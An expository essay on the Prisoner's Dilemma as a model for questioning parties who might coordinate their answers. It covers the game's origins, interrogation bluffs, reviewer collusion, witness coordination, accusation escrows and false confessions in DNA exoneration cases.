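# The Prisoner's Dilemma as a model for questioning parties who may coordinate their answers

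## The Prisoner's Dilemma and its interrogation story

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two parties in which each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stayed silent. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and political scientists mostly use it to model price wars, arms races and public goods, and for them the prison story is mostly incidental. The story matters more to a questioner who wants the truth but cannot check it, such as a detective, a competition regulator, a survey designer or a developer of AI systems. Such a questioner may be able to get the truth by separating the parties who know the facts and rewarding each for speaking against the others. People usually use the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why this should work.

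The story runs as follows. The police are holding two suspects, A and B, in separate rooms. They can prove a minor offence against both, and they suspect a serious one. Each suspect can stay silent or confess, and a confession implicates the other. A prosecutor tells each of them what sentences will follow:

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: 1 year, B: 1 year | A: 10 years, B: 0 years |
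| **A confesses** | A: 0 years, B: 10 years | A: 5 years, B: 5 years |

Game theorists call such a table a payoff matrix and usually label the two moves "cooperate" and "defect". Those labels are confusing in an interrogation, because a suspect who cooperates with the police has defected from a partner. The labels "stay silent" and "confess" are clearer.

### Why both suspects confess

A does not know what B will do. If B stays silent, A serves one year for staying silent and none for confessing. If B confesses, A serves ten years for staying silent and five for confessing. Confessing shortens A's sentence by one year in the first case and five in the second, so A can choose it without predicting what B will do. A move that is best whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. B faces the same sentences, so confessing is dominant for B too.

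The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each suspect needs to know only their own payoffs to follow this argument. A does not have to know what the prosecutor offered B, or whether B reasons well. The exact numbers don't matter either, so long as each suspect ranks the outcomes in the same order: confessing alone is best, then mutual silence, then mutual confession, and staying silent alone is worst.

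Mutual confession is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. If both stay silent, either can reduce a one-year sentence to nothing by confessing. If only one confesses, the silent one can reduce ten years to five by confessing as well. If both confess, neither gains by switching to silence, since whichever of them switched would serve ten years instead of five.

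Yet both suspects would prefer mutual silence, which gets them one year each, to mutual confession, which gets them five. But the harm of a confession falls mostly on the other suspect. If B is silent, A's confession saves A one year and adds nine to B's sentence.

The Prisoner's Dilemma differs from a coordination game because each suspect has a dominant strategy. A coordination game has several equilibria, and each party's best move depends on what it expects the others to do. The dilemma becomes a coordination game if a single number in the matrix changes, so that a suspect who confesses alone serves two years instead of none. Silence is then the better reply to silence (one year against two), while confession is still the better reply to confession (five against ten). Mutual silence and mutual confession are both equilibria, so A has to guess what B will do. A should stay silent only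 if the probability that B stays silent is greater than five in six.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses an intermediate case, in which the two-year sentence applies to B alone. Confessing is still A's dominant strategy, and B, who can work this out, will confess too. The result is the same as in the original game, but it now depends on B knowing A's payoffs and trusting A to act on them.

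The matrix also gives each suspect exactly two moves. In one family of variants, a player can opt out, which gives both players a result between mutual confession and mutual silence. Suppose either suspect could opt out and the result would be three years each. Confession would no longer be dominant, because a suspect whose partner confesses would get three years by opting out and five by confessing. Mutual confession would therefore stop being an equilibrium. A questioner who relies on the original argument is thus assuming that neither suspect has a third option worth taking.

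### From a matrix to a story

The game's payoff matrix is older than the story about prisoners. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked on military strategy, wanted to know whether people would play a Nash equilibrium when its payoffs were poor. They asked two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play the same game a hundred times. The players learned each other's choices after each round but could not otherwise communicate.

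*On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that the stakes were pennies and the two positions were unequal. When both players made the move that corresponds to silence, the first earned half a cent and the second a full cent. When both made the move that corresponds to confession, the first earned nothing and the second half a cent. Over a hundred rounds, mutual confession, which is the equilibrium, would have paid them nothing and 50 cents, and mutual silence would have paid them 50 cents and a dollar. They finished with 40 cents and 65 cents, a total of $1.05 out of a possible $1.50, compared with 50 cents at equilibrium.

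According to a story by Barkley Rosser that Econlib (2013) reprinted, the mathematician tried cooperating first, Alchian took some time to reciprocate, and their cooperation broke down just before the end. The anecdote was told more than sixty years after the event, so it is weak evidence.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies, and they thought a "split the difference" principle did better. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed that principle as a supplement to the usual theory of bargaining. Nash objected, in comments that Flood and Dresher printed in their report, that a hundred rounds between the same two people are "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate games, because a player can respond in one round to what the other did in the last. He suggested rotating the players and not telling them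 what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. Roth records that Flood and Dresher welcomed the comments but kept their interpretation.

Nash seems to have been right, at least about what the experiment tested. Constant confession is still the strict equilibrium of a game with a known last round, as he conceded, but he did not expect anyone to reason backwards through a hundred moves to find it. We can therefore learn rather little from the experiment about two suspects who choose once, but we can learn something about two people who expect to go on dealing with each other, as people under questioning often do.

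Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician who had supervised Nash's doctorate, introduced the suspects in May 1950. He was due to give a talk on game theory to psychologists at Stanford and needed something easier to follow than a table of numbers. His one-page handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", stayed unpublished for decades; Rasmusen (2005) learned of it from Tucker by letter in the 1980s. In an earlier essay, Rasmusen credits the story with a deeper understanding than the mathematics alone could give, since the theorists at RAND had only a two-by-two matrix that "generated perverse results".

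*Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces the handout's terms, which use rewards and fines instead of the familiar years in prison. A man who confesses alone receives a reward of one unit, and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free. The familiar district attorney, who is sure of the suspects' guilt but short of evidence and can fall back on a minor charge, appeared in print in 1957, in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions*. That book also contains the earliest known printed use of "prisoner's dilemma", a name many accounts credit to Tucker.

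Flood and Dresher built the game to test an idea in mathematics, and Tucker's story was a teaching aid. None of this work involved an actual interrogation, and the one pair of people whose play Flood and Dresher reported in detail played a game with no prosecutor, crime or confession. Any support the Prisoner's Dilemma gives to a method of questioning has to come from the logic of the matrix and from evidence gathered elsewhere.

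### The prosecutor's side of the table

Most writing about the game takes the suspects' side, and much of it looks for conditions under which the players would, or should, make the move that corresponds to silence. A questioner has to read it for the opposite purpose, because anything that helps the suspects stay silent together is a weakness in the interrogation.

Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García argue that the usual description leaves out a third player, the prosecutor, who sets the payoffs and is hardly neutral. The suspects cannot bargain with each other, but each is in effect bargaining with the prosecutor, who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in each room. They think the suspects would be less likely to confess if nobody could make such offers.

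The prosecutor's evidence fixes two of the sentences in the matrix, which are one year each if nobody talks and ten years for a suspect who can be convicted only on the partner's testimony. The prosecutor can choose the other two. For confession to be dominant, a suspect who confesses alone must get less than one year, and suspects who both confess must get less than ten each. Without the prosecutor's offers, the first condition fails, since a lone confessor would be volunteering for a conviction that silence might have avoided.

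The same condition explains the odd reward in Tucker's handout. His suspects went free if both kept quiet, so only a payment could make confessing more attractive than staying silent with a silent partner. Without it, a suspect whose partner kept quiet would have gained nothing by confessing, and mutual silence would have been an equilibrium alongside mutual confession.

Neither condition requires that the suspects end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Suppose the prosecutor offered six months each for a double confession. Confession would still be dominant and the prosecutor would still get two confessions, but there would be no dilemma, because six months is better than a year. The questioner needs confession to be dominant. The dilemma arises when the questioner also wants heavy sentences, and as a side effect it gives the suspects a reason to wish they had agreed beforehand to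 say nothing.

An outcome that is bad for the two suspects can be good for other people. The economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff illustrate this with two soft-drink companies in their Econlib entry on the game. If both companies charge high prices, each makes $10 million a month. If both cut prices, each makes $9 million. If only one cuts prices, it makes $12 million and its rival makes $7 million. Cutting prices is the dominant strategy for each company, and both earn less when both follow it, but their customers benefit. Similarly, prisoners who cooperate with each other under interrogation make convictions harder to get.

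Some economists of crime go further and treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as a device built on purpose. In *Trust, Salience and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2010) note that partners in crime usually have valuable information about each other, and they list the game among the schemes for extracting it. They mention in passing that authorities have long used such schemes, against tribes allied to resist the Roman Empire and bandits in thirteenth-century England.

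### What an interrogator borrows

An interrogator who uses the argument relies on the conditions under which it holds. Six of these conditions matter for questioning, and the following sections test each one.

- The suspects are in separate rooms. They cannot exchange messages, and neither learns what the other has chosen until both have committed themselves. The story leaves out whatever they may have agreed before the arrest.
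- Each suspect has an individual reward to gain and believes in it. The prosecutor must have the power to grant the lighter sentence, and the suspect must expect the prosecutor to keep the bargain once the confession is signed.
- The choice comes once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's telling, a suspect who wants to confess must leave a note with the jailer before the next morning, and that is the end of it. There is no later round in which a partner could retaliate.
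- The suspects have no ties outside the game. Each cares about years in prison and about little else, so loyalty, shame and fear of the partner's friends do not enter into the decision unless someone has already counted them in the payoffs.
- The suspects choose independently. A compares silence with confession while holding B's choice fixed, which is harder to justify if the two reason so much alike that their choices tend to match.
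- The confession is worth having. Luce and Raiffa's district attorney is certain that the suspects are guilty, and a classroom version, EconPort's *Should the prisoners confess?*, states outright that they committed the crime. Once guilt is settled in advance, confessing and telling the truth are the same act. But the matrix contains only sentences, with no entry for what actually happened, and two innocent people who received the prosecutor's offer would be looking at the same four cells.

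## When the best answer depends on what others are expected to say

In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect's best choice does not depend on what the partner is expected to do. Cooper et al. (1996), who studied the game in the laboratory, write that a player "should fink regardless of her expectation" about her rival, where finking corresponds to confessing. An easy test of whether two suspects are in this game is to ask whether A's answer could change if A learned beforehand whether B had talked. If it could, A is playing a different game, even if the prosecutor has offered exactly the sentences in the matrix.

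This can easily happen because suspects care about more than years in prison. Including their other concerns in the payoffs may change only one cell of the matrix, but that is enough to produce a coordination game, as the two-year sentence for a lone confessor did.

### A price for informing on a silent partner

Keep the prosecutor's sentences as they were, and suppose that a silent partner's friends will take revenge on an informer. A regards the revenge as equal to four more years in prison. If both suspects confess, neither has a grievance against the other and nobody takes revenge. A's costs, in years or their equivalent, are now these:

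| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 1 | 10 |
| **A confesses** | 0 + 4 = 4 | 5 |

B is in the same position. Silence is now the best reply to silence, since it brings one year instead of four, but confession is still the best reply to confession, since it brings five years instead of ten. The game therefore has two equilibria, and A has to guess whether B will stay silent or confess.

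Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B staying silent. A's expected sentence is *p* + 10(1 − *p*) if A stays silent and 4*p* + 5(1 − *p*) if A confesses. Silence gives the shorter expected sentence when 3*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is greater than 5/8 (62.5 per cent). The 3 is the extra time A serves by confessing when B stays silent, and the 5 is the extra time A serves by staying silent when B confesses. Two suspects facing the same offer and the same evidence can therefore give different answers if one thinks the partner is 60 per cent likely to stay silent and the other thinks 65 per cent.

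If the revenge is worth *r* years, the threshold is 5/(4 + *r*). Confession is no longer dominant once the revenge is worth more than one year, and at six years the threshold falls to one half. The threshold never reaches zero, so mutual confession remains an equilibrium however severe the revenge. A suspect who is sure that the partner has talked has nothing extra to fear from talking too. A gang protects itself better if it punishes every informer, including those whose partners also talked. If A faces four years' worth of revenge for talking, whether or not B also talks, A prefers silence when the chance of B's silence is above one in four. Above five years' worth, silence is dominant.

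A prosecutor who wants to restore the original game has to counter those four years. A lighter sentence isn't possible, because a lone confessor already serves no time. Protection from the friends would work if A believed in it. So would a reward worth more than three years, similar to the payment in Tucker's handout.

### The bluff that the partner has talked

The prosecutor can also try to lower *p* without changing the payoffs. Suppose an officer falsely tells A that B has already confessed. In the original matrix the lie makes no difference, because A was going to confess anyway, but in the altered game it can change A's decision. If A is initially 80 per cent confident that B will stay silent, the expected sentence is 2.8 years for silence and 4.2 for confession, so A stays silent. If A believes the officer completely, silence means ten years and confession five. Even partial belief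 can be enough. If A gives the officer's statement a 22 per cent chance of being true, and otherwise remains as confident in B as before, *p* falls just below 5/8 and A should confess.

This bluff was one of the issues in *Frazier v. Cupp*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1969. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Oregon police questioned Frazier about a killing in September 1964. He admitted being with his cousin Rawls that night but denied being with anyone else. The officer falsely told him that the police had brought Rawls in and that Rawls had confessed. Frazier eventually gave a full confession, and the Court rejected his argument that it was involuntary. *Interrogation*, a guide from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office in California, gives the general rule that a lie to the suspect does not by itself make a statement involuntary.

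Whether the lie made Frazier talk is less clear. He was still reluctant after hearing it, and began his story only when the officer sympathetically suggested that the victim had started a fight by making sexual advances. When Frazier then said that he had better get a lawyer before he got into more trouble, the officer replied, "You can't be in any more trouble than you are in now." That remark was about the payoffs, since it implied that Frazier had nothing left to protect by staying silent. The case therefore shows that courts permit the bluff, but is weak evidence that it works.

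The bluff can also work only so well on a suspect who knows the law. If officers would say that the partner had confessed whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change *p*. The bluff works only on suspects who think the police would not lie about this, or who forget under pressure that they might.

### Loyalty and the prospect of meeting again

Cooper et al. tested two leading explanations of why people in these games so often fail to "fink": altruism and a wish to build a reputation. In an interrogation, these correspond roughly to loyalty and the expectation of further dealings. Either can keep a suspect from informing on a partner, as the threat of vengeful friends can.

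Suppose A minds a year of B's imprisonment a third as much as a year of their own. If B stays silent, informing is as bad for A as serving three and a third years, because B gets ten, while staying silent is as bad as serving one and a third. If B confesses, the equivalent figures are ten years for silence and six and two-thirds for confession. Silence is therefore better for A when the probability that B stays silent is above 5/8, which is again the threshold. Much less affection than this would upset the original argument, since confession stops being dominant once A gives B's years more than a ninth of the weight of A's own.

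*The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, argues that because people sympathize with their partners, one rarely meets a true Prisoner's Dilemma. It adds that betrayal hurts less when one can at least say that one did not inform on a friend, which would make silence more attractive even when the partner informs. "Rarely" may be too strong, since partners in crime are not always friends, and some would be glad to see the other go to prison. But a questioner cannot tell from the prison sentences alone whether a given pair is in the dilemma.

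Repeated dealings can create a threat even when the suspects have no friends to enforce it and no affection for each other. Suppose that each time the police arrest A and B, there is a probability *δ* that they will arrest them together again and make the same offers. Each suspect follows a strategy called grim trigger, staying silent until the other confesses and confessing every time after that. A lone confession saves A one year now but raises A's sentence at each later arrest from one year to five. The expected number of later arrests is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so silence can last if the expected extra time in prison, 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*) years, is more than the one year saved. This is true when *δ* is greater than 1/5.

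Economists usually call this a condition on patience, because *δ* can also stand for how much the suspects care about the next occasion compared with this one. With an even chance of another arrest each time, the expected future loss is four years, the same as the revenge in the example above. If A thinks B will either follow grim trigger or confess every time, the threshold for trusting B is again 5/8. Patience makes lasting silence possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two very patient suspects who each expect the other to confess will both keep confessing. The argument also fails if both suspects know which arrest will be the last, because neither has a reason to stay silent then, and the unravelling that Nash conceded for a hundred-round game starts from there.

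Cartels are a standard example of lasting silence, because their members meet in the market repeatedly. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes a more unusual case, in which the parties have never met. Large computer science conferences let reviewers bid for the submissions they would like to assess, and some reviewers now advertise for partners on public platforms. Each partner bids for the other's paper and, if assigned it, gives it an inflated score. The conference is the questioner, and it wants each reviewer's honest opinion.

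In theory, the arrangement should collapse. Once a reviewer has the partner's paper, writing an inflated review takes effort and risks a penalty, while the fate of the reviewer's own paper depends on the partner's separate decision, so honesty is the dominant strategy. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to bid for the other's paper, to reveal which paper to bid for, or even to answer the advertisement. Xing and Brian prove that this holds no matter how much an inflated review is worth.

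Yet the advertisements reappear every submission cycle. Xing and Brian attribute this to enforcement. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines recur every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who kept their side of the bargain. If two reviewers always got each other's papers, the deal could last under grim trigger whenever *δ* exceeded the payoff lost by writing an inflated review divided by the payoff gained from receiving one. In practice, bids often fail, which makes the deal harder to sustain, and above a certain rate of detection it fails however patient the reviewers are.

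The defence they single out is to assign papers partly at random. A reviewer whose partner did not get the paper then cannot tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid, so the partners can no longer police each other. An interrogator could similarly make it hard for suspects to learn afterwards who talked, though a confession used as testimony in open court is difficult to hide. The evidence for the model is limited, because the advertisements show that people look for such deals but not how many go through with them.

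### What players do when they know the other's move

If players cared only about money, learning the other player's move in a Prisoner's Dilemma would not change their choice. Shafir and Tversky (1992) tested this in *Thinking through uncertainty*. Their subjects played a series of one-shot games, each against a different opponent. In some games, subjects did not know the opponent's move. In others, the experimenters told them the move, presenting this as a randomly awarded bonus.

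Among players who knew that their opponent had made the confessing move, 97 per cent confessed too, compared with 84 per cent of those who knew that the opponent had stayed silent and only 63 per cent of those who did not know. This is odd because a player who would confess whichever move the opponent had made should also confess without knowing the move, a rule that decision theorists call the sure-thing principle. Shafir and Tversky's explanation is that people facing an uncertain choice often do not think through each possibility.

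Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, found the same pattern with 72 students, who each played 150 rounds. The students confessed in 80.1 per cent of rounds when they knew the opponent had confessed, 69.9 per cent when they knew the opponent had stayed silent, and 64.1 per cent when they did not know the opponent's choice. The researchers also used response times to separate a player's initial leaning from the preference that builds up during deliberation. Compared with not knowing the opponent's choice, learning that the opponent had confessed shifted the initial leaning away from silence, but learning that the opponent had stayed silent did not. The preference for confessing that built up during deliberation was weakest when players did not know the opponent's choice.

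These results complicate the claim that a bluff is wasted in a true dilemma. It is wasted on a player who cares only about the payoffs and thinks the choice through. But news of a confession raised the confession rate by 16 percentage points in the 2026 experiment and by 34 in the original one, in games where the money made confession dominant. This is probably partly because players did not reason as the theory assumes, and partly because they cared about how they treated a trusting opponent and so were never in a true dilemma.

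Separate rooms may also encourage silence, because they keep each party from knowing what the other has said, and these players stayed silent most often when they didn't know. But it would be rash to conclude that a detective should tell a suspect that the partner is holding out, because the students in the 2026 experiment earned about five dollars and their opponents did not exist.

Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, compared how women in a German prison and female students played the game. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners* (2013), two players who both stayed silent earned seven points each, which the experimenters later converted to euros. If both confessed, they earned three points each. If only one confessed, she earned nine points and the other earned one point. When the players chose simultaneously,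 55 per cent of the inmates stayed silent, compared with 37 per cent of the students.

In a second version, one player chose first and the other saw that choice before replying. The share of students who opened with silence rose to 63 per cent, while the inmates' share hardly changed. Second movers in both groups answered confession with confession, with one exception among the inmates, and were more likely to stay silent if the first mover had. A first mover who expects this does better on average by opening with silence if the chance of silence in return is better than one in three. One would therefore expect the rise among students even if they wanted only points, so long as they thought others might reciprocate. This also gives a questioner a reason not to pass one party's answer on to the next, because a first party who knows the second will hear it may gain by keeping quiet.

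Lange thought that life in prison rewards people who cooperate. Both researchers warned that inmates, unlike students on a large campus, might well meet the other participants afterwards. If so, the inmates were not playing a one-off game, and their silence may reflect the prospect of meeting again more than any special loyalty. The 55 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how many real suspects would stay silent, since these players risked only a few euros and were choosing between two letters.

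### Witnesses who will speak only if others do

Sometimes each party would like to tell the truth but keeps quiet for fear of being the only one to speak. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) describe how many victims of a serial harasser would support another victim's complaint, but none wants to make the first. They call this a "claimant's dilemma", though they compare it to the stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but may each settle for a hare. The victims are worse off than the hunters in one way, because they often do not know whether there are other victims.

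People are reluctant to report harassment alone because a lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish. Some also hold back because they are unsure whether what happened to them was harassment until they hear that others objected to the same conduct.

This case reverses the arithmetic of the retaliation example. Suppose an accusation succeeds only if two witnesses make it, success is worth 3 to each of them, and a witness who accuses alone suffers 5 in retaliation. A witness should speak if the chance that the other will speak is greater than 5/8. There is one equilibrium in which both stay silent and another in which both speak. Here the questioner wants the witnesses to trust each other to speak.

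In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) study how this affects the value of an accusation as evidence. In their model, a potential offender has several opportunities to commit an offence, and a different witness observes each one. The witnesses report simultaneously. Each wants the guilty convicted, suffers retaliation after accusing someone who is then acquitted, and has some private sympathy or grudge towards the accused.

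The verdict can depend on whether the judge aggregates the charges. Suppose the standard of proof is 90 per cent, and the defendant has committed each of two offences with an independent probability of 80 per cent. Neither charge meets the standard, so a judge who considers them separately acquits. But the probability that the defendant committed at least one of the offences is 96 per cent, so a judge who aggregates them convicts.

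In the model, aggregation ruins the testimony if the punishment is severe, even though it seems sensible. The judge convicts only when both witnesses accuse. A first offence then adds little risk of conviction and a second would add more, so offenders stop at one. Someone who has witnessed an offence can therefore infer that the other witness probably saw nothing and is less likely to accuse, so she risks being the only accuser. Someone who saw nothing has more reason to expect the other witness to accuse.

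A witness accuses when her private preference for acquittal falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is *b* + *c* − *c*/(*qQ*₁) if she saw an offence and *c* − *c*/(*qQ*₀) if she did not. Here *b* is the weight she gives to punishing the guilty, *c* is her loss from retaliation and *q* is the probability of conviction when both witnesses accuse. *Q*₁ and *Q*₀ are the probabilities that the other witness accuses, given that she herself did or did not see an offence. Witnesses below both cutoffs always accuse, those above both never do, and only those in between answer according to what they saw. If *Q*₁ and *Q*₀ were equal, the gap between the cutoffs would be *b*. Because *Q*₁ is smaller, the gap is narrower, and Pei and Strulovici prove that it shrinks towards zero as the punishment grows. In the limit, two accusations give the judge no information. With more witnesses, each becomes more likely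 to accuse, while all their reports together carry less information.

If the judge considers the charges separately, the offender's decisions become independent, so what one witness saw is no evidence of what the other saw, and the gap returns to *b*. A milder punishment can also help. Over some range of penalties, anyone who offends does so twice, so a genuine witness has good reason to expect the other witness's support. The threat of retaliation then improves the testimony, because it mainly deters people who saw nothing.

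The model depends heavily on the assumption that offenders calculate how many offences they can get away with, and its extreme results are not forecasts. The point about witnesses applies more generally. When parties speak only if they expect others to, their statements are more informative if honest parties have better reason than dishonest ones to expect support. Schemes that pay people for matching reports have a related problem, because they have equilibria in which the answers carry no information.

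### Holding accusations until there are enough of them

Ayres and Unkovic propose a way to remove the disadvantage of going first. A victim deposits an allegation with a trusted escrow agent, who keeps it secret until a set number of people have accused the same person and then forwards all the allegations together. No depositor knows whether she is the first. The secrecy also makes allegations harder to copy. If a public complaint mentions unwelcome hugging, later complaints of hugging may be imitations, but two people who deposit the same detail without knowing about each other corroborate it, unless they have colluded outside the escrow.

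The risk is that the escrow swallows complaints that would otherwise have reached the authorities. To weigh the two effects, Ayres and Unkovic simulated harassment by professors at a university. Without an escrow, each victim has a 10 per cent chance of making an initial complaint. With one, 5 per cent of those who would have complained openly make a deposit instead, and so do 15 per cent of those who would have kept quiet. Two deposits trigger a release. The chance that a harasser faces an investigation changes as follows:

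| Number of victims | Without escrow | With escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |

Across all harassers the average rises from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent, and about three-quarters of deposits never find a match. The inputs came from an informal poll of professors and students, so the table illustrates a mechanism and does not predict what a real escrow would do. The gain also depends on few people switching to the escrow when they would otherwise have complained openly. On the same assumptions, it disappears for a harasser with two victims if about 12 per cent of them switch instead of 5, and for a harasser with four victims if about 40 per cent do. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors make an open complaint at any time, which should recover some of the losses.

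Pei and Strulovici doubt that secrecy can make testimony reliable. If an accusation stays hidden until a second one arrives, a person with a grudge can accuse at no risk, so the problem becomes false accusations instead of missing true ones. The economists Lee and Suen, who studied the timing of allegations, raise a different objection. They considered Callisto, an escrow system that holds a student's report until another student names the same person. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, they found that two reports released this way are less credible than two made openly. An open accusation can bring other victims forward, and sealing it removes that benefit along with the temptation to wait and see. "Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect," Lee said. The loss is greatest where some victims would have spoken openly anyway, which is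 also where escrow does worst in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation.

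## A confession compared with a true answer

In the standard story, the prosecutor rewards A and B for saying that they committed the crime, and the reward is the same whether or not they did. If suspects care only about their sentences, their confessions are useless as evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each suspect's sentence depends only on what the two of them say.
2. An innocent suspect therefore faces the same four possible sentences as a guilty one.
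3. Confessing is dominant for anyone who faces those sentences, so the innocent confess too.
4. A statement that both the guilty and the innocent are certain to make tells the questioner nothing about who is guilty.

Suppose the police think there is a 60 per cent chance that A and B committed a robbery together, and a 40 per cent chance that neither was involved. Out of 100 such pairs, 60 would be guilty and 40 innocent. If all of them confessed, the police should still put the chance of guilt at 60 per cent. More generally, if a guilty suspect confesses with probability *g* and an innocent one with probability *i*, the chance of guilt after a confession is 0.6*g*/(0.6*g* + 0.4*i*). If innocent suspects confessed half as often as guilty ones, a confession would raise the estimate to 75 per cent.

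Economists call a scheme incentive compatible if honesty is each party's best choice when the others are honest. Here, honesty means that guilty suspects confess and innocent ones stay silent. A guilty suspect with an honest partner serves five years for confessing and ten for staying silent, so honesty is the better choice. But an innocent suspect with an honest partner serves one year for staying silent and none for falsely confessing, so the scheme is not incentive compatible.

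Most innocent people do not confess to robberies, so some part of the argument must be wrong about real suspects or real offers. There are at least three ways to change it.

### Paying only for details that the police can check

The prosecutor could reduce the sentence only if the confession includes a fact that the police can check and have kept secret, such as where the robbers hid the gun. A confession without such a fact counts as silence. Guilty suspects then face the original game, while innocent ones have nothing to gain by confessing. The scheme is incentive compatible, and a confession with the right detail raises the estimate from 60 per cent to 100 per cent.

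This works less well if innocent suspects can sometimes give the detail. If they have a one in ten chance of guessing it and all of them try, a correct detail raises the estimate to 94 per cent. The prosecutor could discourage guessing by adding six weeks to the sentence for a wrong answer, which is just enough to make silence better for an innocent suspect with a silent partner. But if the innocent always know the detail, a correct answer leaves the estimate at 60 per cent.

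They may know it because the police have told them, usually without meaning to. In *Substance of False Confessions*, Garrett (2010) examined the confessions of people whom DNA evidence later cleared, and found that all but two of them had described the crime in accurate detail. His follow-up, *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, covers 26 newer cases, and again all but two of the confessions contained details that matched the crime scene. In nine of these cases, courts convicted the defendants even though DNA tests had already excluded them. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University now lists 455 DNA exonerations in the United States, more than 100 of them involving false confessions. In nearly all of those, prosecutors had argued that the confession included details only the culprit could have known.

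These figures probably overstate how often false confessions contain such details, because a confession without them is less likely to end in a conviction. They still show that a matching detail is weak evidence unless the police can prove that the suspect mentioned it first, which a full recording of the interrogation would help them do. The same problem arises when questioners compare separate accounts, because an officer can give the same detail to both parties.

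### Innocent suspects who mind lying

Innocent suspects may be more reluctant to confess than guilty ones because their confessions would be lies. Suppose an innocent suspect regards signing a false confession as equal to four more years in prison. The innocent then face the same payoffs as members of a gang that punishes every informer, while confession remains dominant for the guilty. The scheme is incentive compatible, but the innocent are in a coordination game. A questioner can push them into a false confession by falsely claiming that the partner has confessed, unless they dislike lying enough to make silence dominant.

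*Seeking Justice, Compromising Truth* (Norris and Redlich, 2014) describes something like this in the case of the Central Park Five. In 1989, New York detectives questioned five teenagers about the rape of a jogger and told each that the others were naming him. Raymond Santana, one of the five, later explained his reasoning: "If you're gonna do it to me, then I'm gonna do it to you." All five admitted taking part and were convicted with no other meaningful evidence. In 2002, another man confessed and his DNA matched. Besides the bluff, the teenagers were under pressure because they were only 14 to 16 years old and some of the interrogations lasted more than twenty hours.

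False confessions seem to occur in groups. Norris and Redlich report that 19 per cent of the first 311 DNA exonerations involved more than one defendant, compared with more than half of the 82 that included a false confession. Garrett (2020) reports that in 16 of the 26 newer cases, groups of people falsely confessed and implicated each other. Age may partly explain this, since juveniles are more likely to offend in groups and to confess falsely.

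The National Registry of Exonerations records wrongful convictions that US courts or officials have overturned. Its *2024 Annual Report* counts 147 exonerations for that year, of which 22 (15 per cent) involved a false confession. Ankney, in *False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, reports false confessions in 438 of the 3,475 exonerations since 1989, or 13 per cent. These figures don't show how likely an innocent suspect is to confess, because nobody knows how many innocent people the police questioned.

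### Innocent suspects who expect an acquittal

In the matrix, a suspect who stays silent is certain to receive the sentence. A real suspect who refuses to confess may go to trial, and a court should be less likely to convict the innocent. But if the other suspect stays silent, the original offer still gives an innocent suspect no reason to prefer a trial, because a lone confessor goes free and even certain acquittal is no better. To change this, the prosecutor has to attach some penalty to confessing.

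Suppose a lone confessor serves six months, and a court would convict an innocent suspect of the minor offence one time in five if the partner said nothing. The innocent suspect then expects 0.2 years for staying silent, compared with 0.5 for a false confession. A guilty suspect still prefers to confess and serve six months, because the police can prove the minor offence and silence would bring a year. The scheme is therefore incentive compatible. Silence is dominant for the innocent only if courts are also more likely than not to acquit an innocent suspect whose partner has falsely confessed, since in that case confessing brings a certain five years and silence risks ten.

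### An experiment with guilty and innocent suspects

Norris and Redlich tested whether innocence affects the choice to confess when the prison sentences do not depend on it. They asked 175 students to imagine that the police had arrested them and a friend for armed robbery. If both denied it, each would serve eight years. If both confessed, each would serve twelve. If only one confessed, that one would serve three years and the other twenty-five. Confessing was therefore dominant for anyone who cared only about the sentence. The researchers varied the guilt of both the student and the friend, and told everyone that the risk of conviction at trial was 90 per cent.

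Of the students in the guilty role, 53 per cent confessed, compared with 18 per cent of those in the innocent role. If the police had initially put the probability of guilt at 60 per cent, a confession would have raised it to 82 per cent.

In a second study, with 218 other students, the police strongly implied that the friend had already confessed. The results of both depended heavily on the friend's guilt:

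| Who was guilty | Students who confessed, first study | Students who confessed after the bluff, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 62% | 56% |
| Only the student | 42% | 29% |
| Only the friend | 30% | 32% |
| Neither | 6% | 11% |

Confessions were informative when the two students were both guilty or both innocent, but much less so when only one was guilty. If the police knew that exactly one was guilty and thought it 60 per cent likely to be A, a confession from A would have raised that probability to 68 per cent in the first study and lowered it to 58 per cent in the second. Neither change means much, because in both studies the difference in confession rates between guilty and innocent students in these mixed pairs could have been due to chance.

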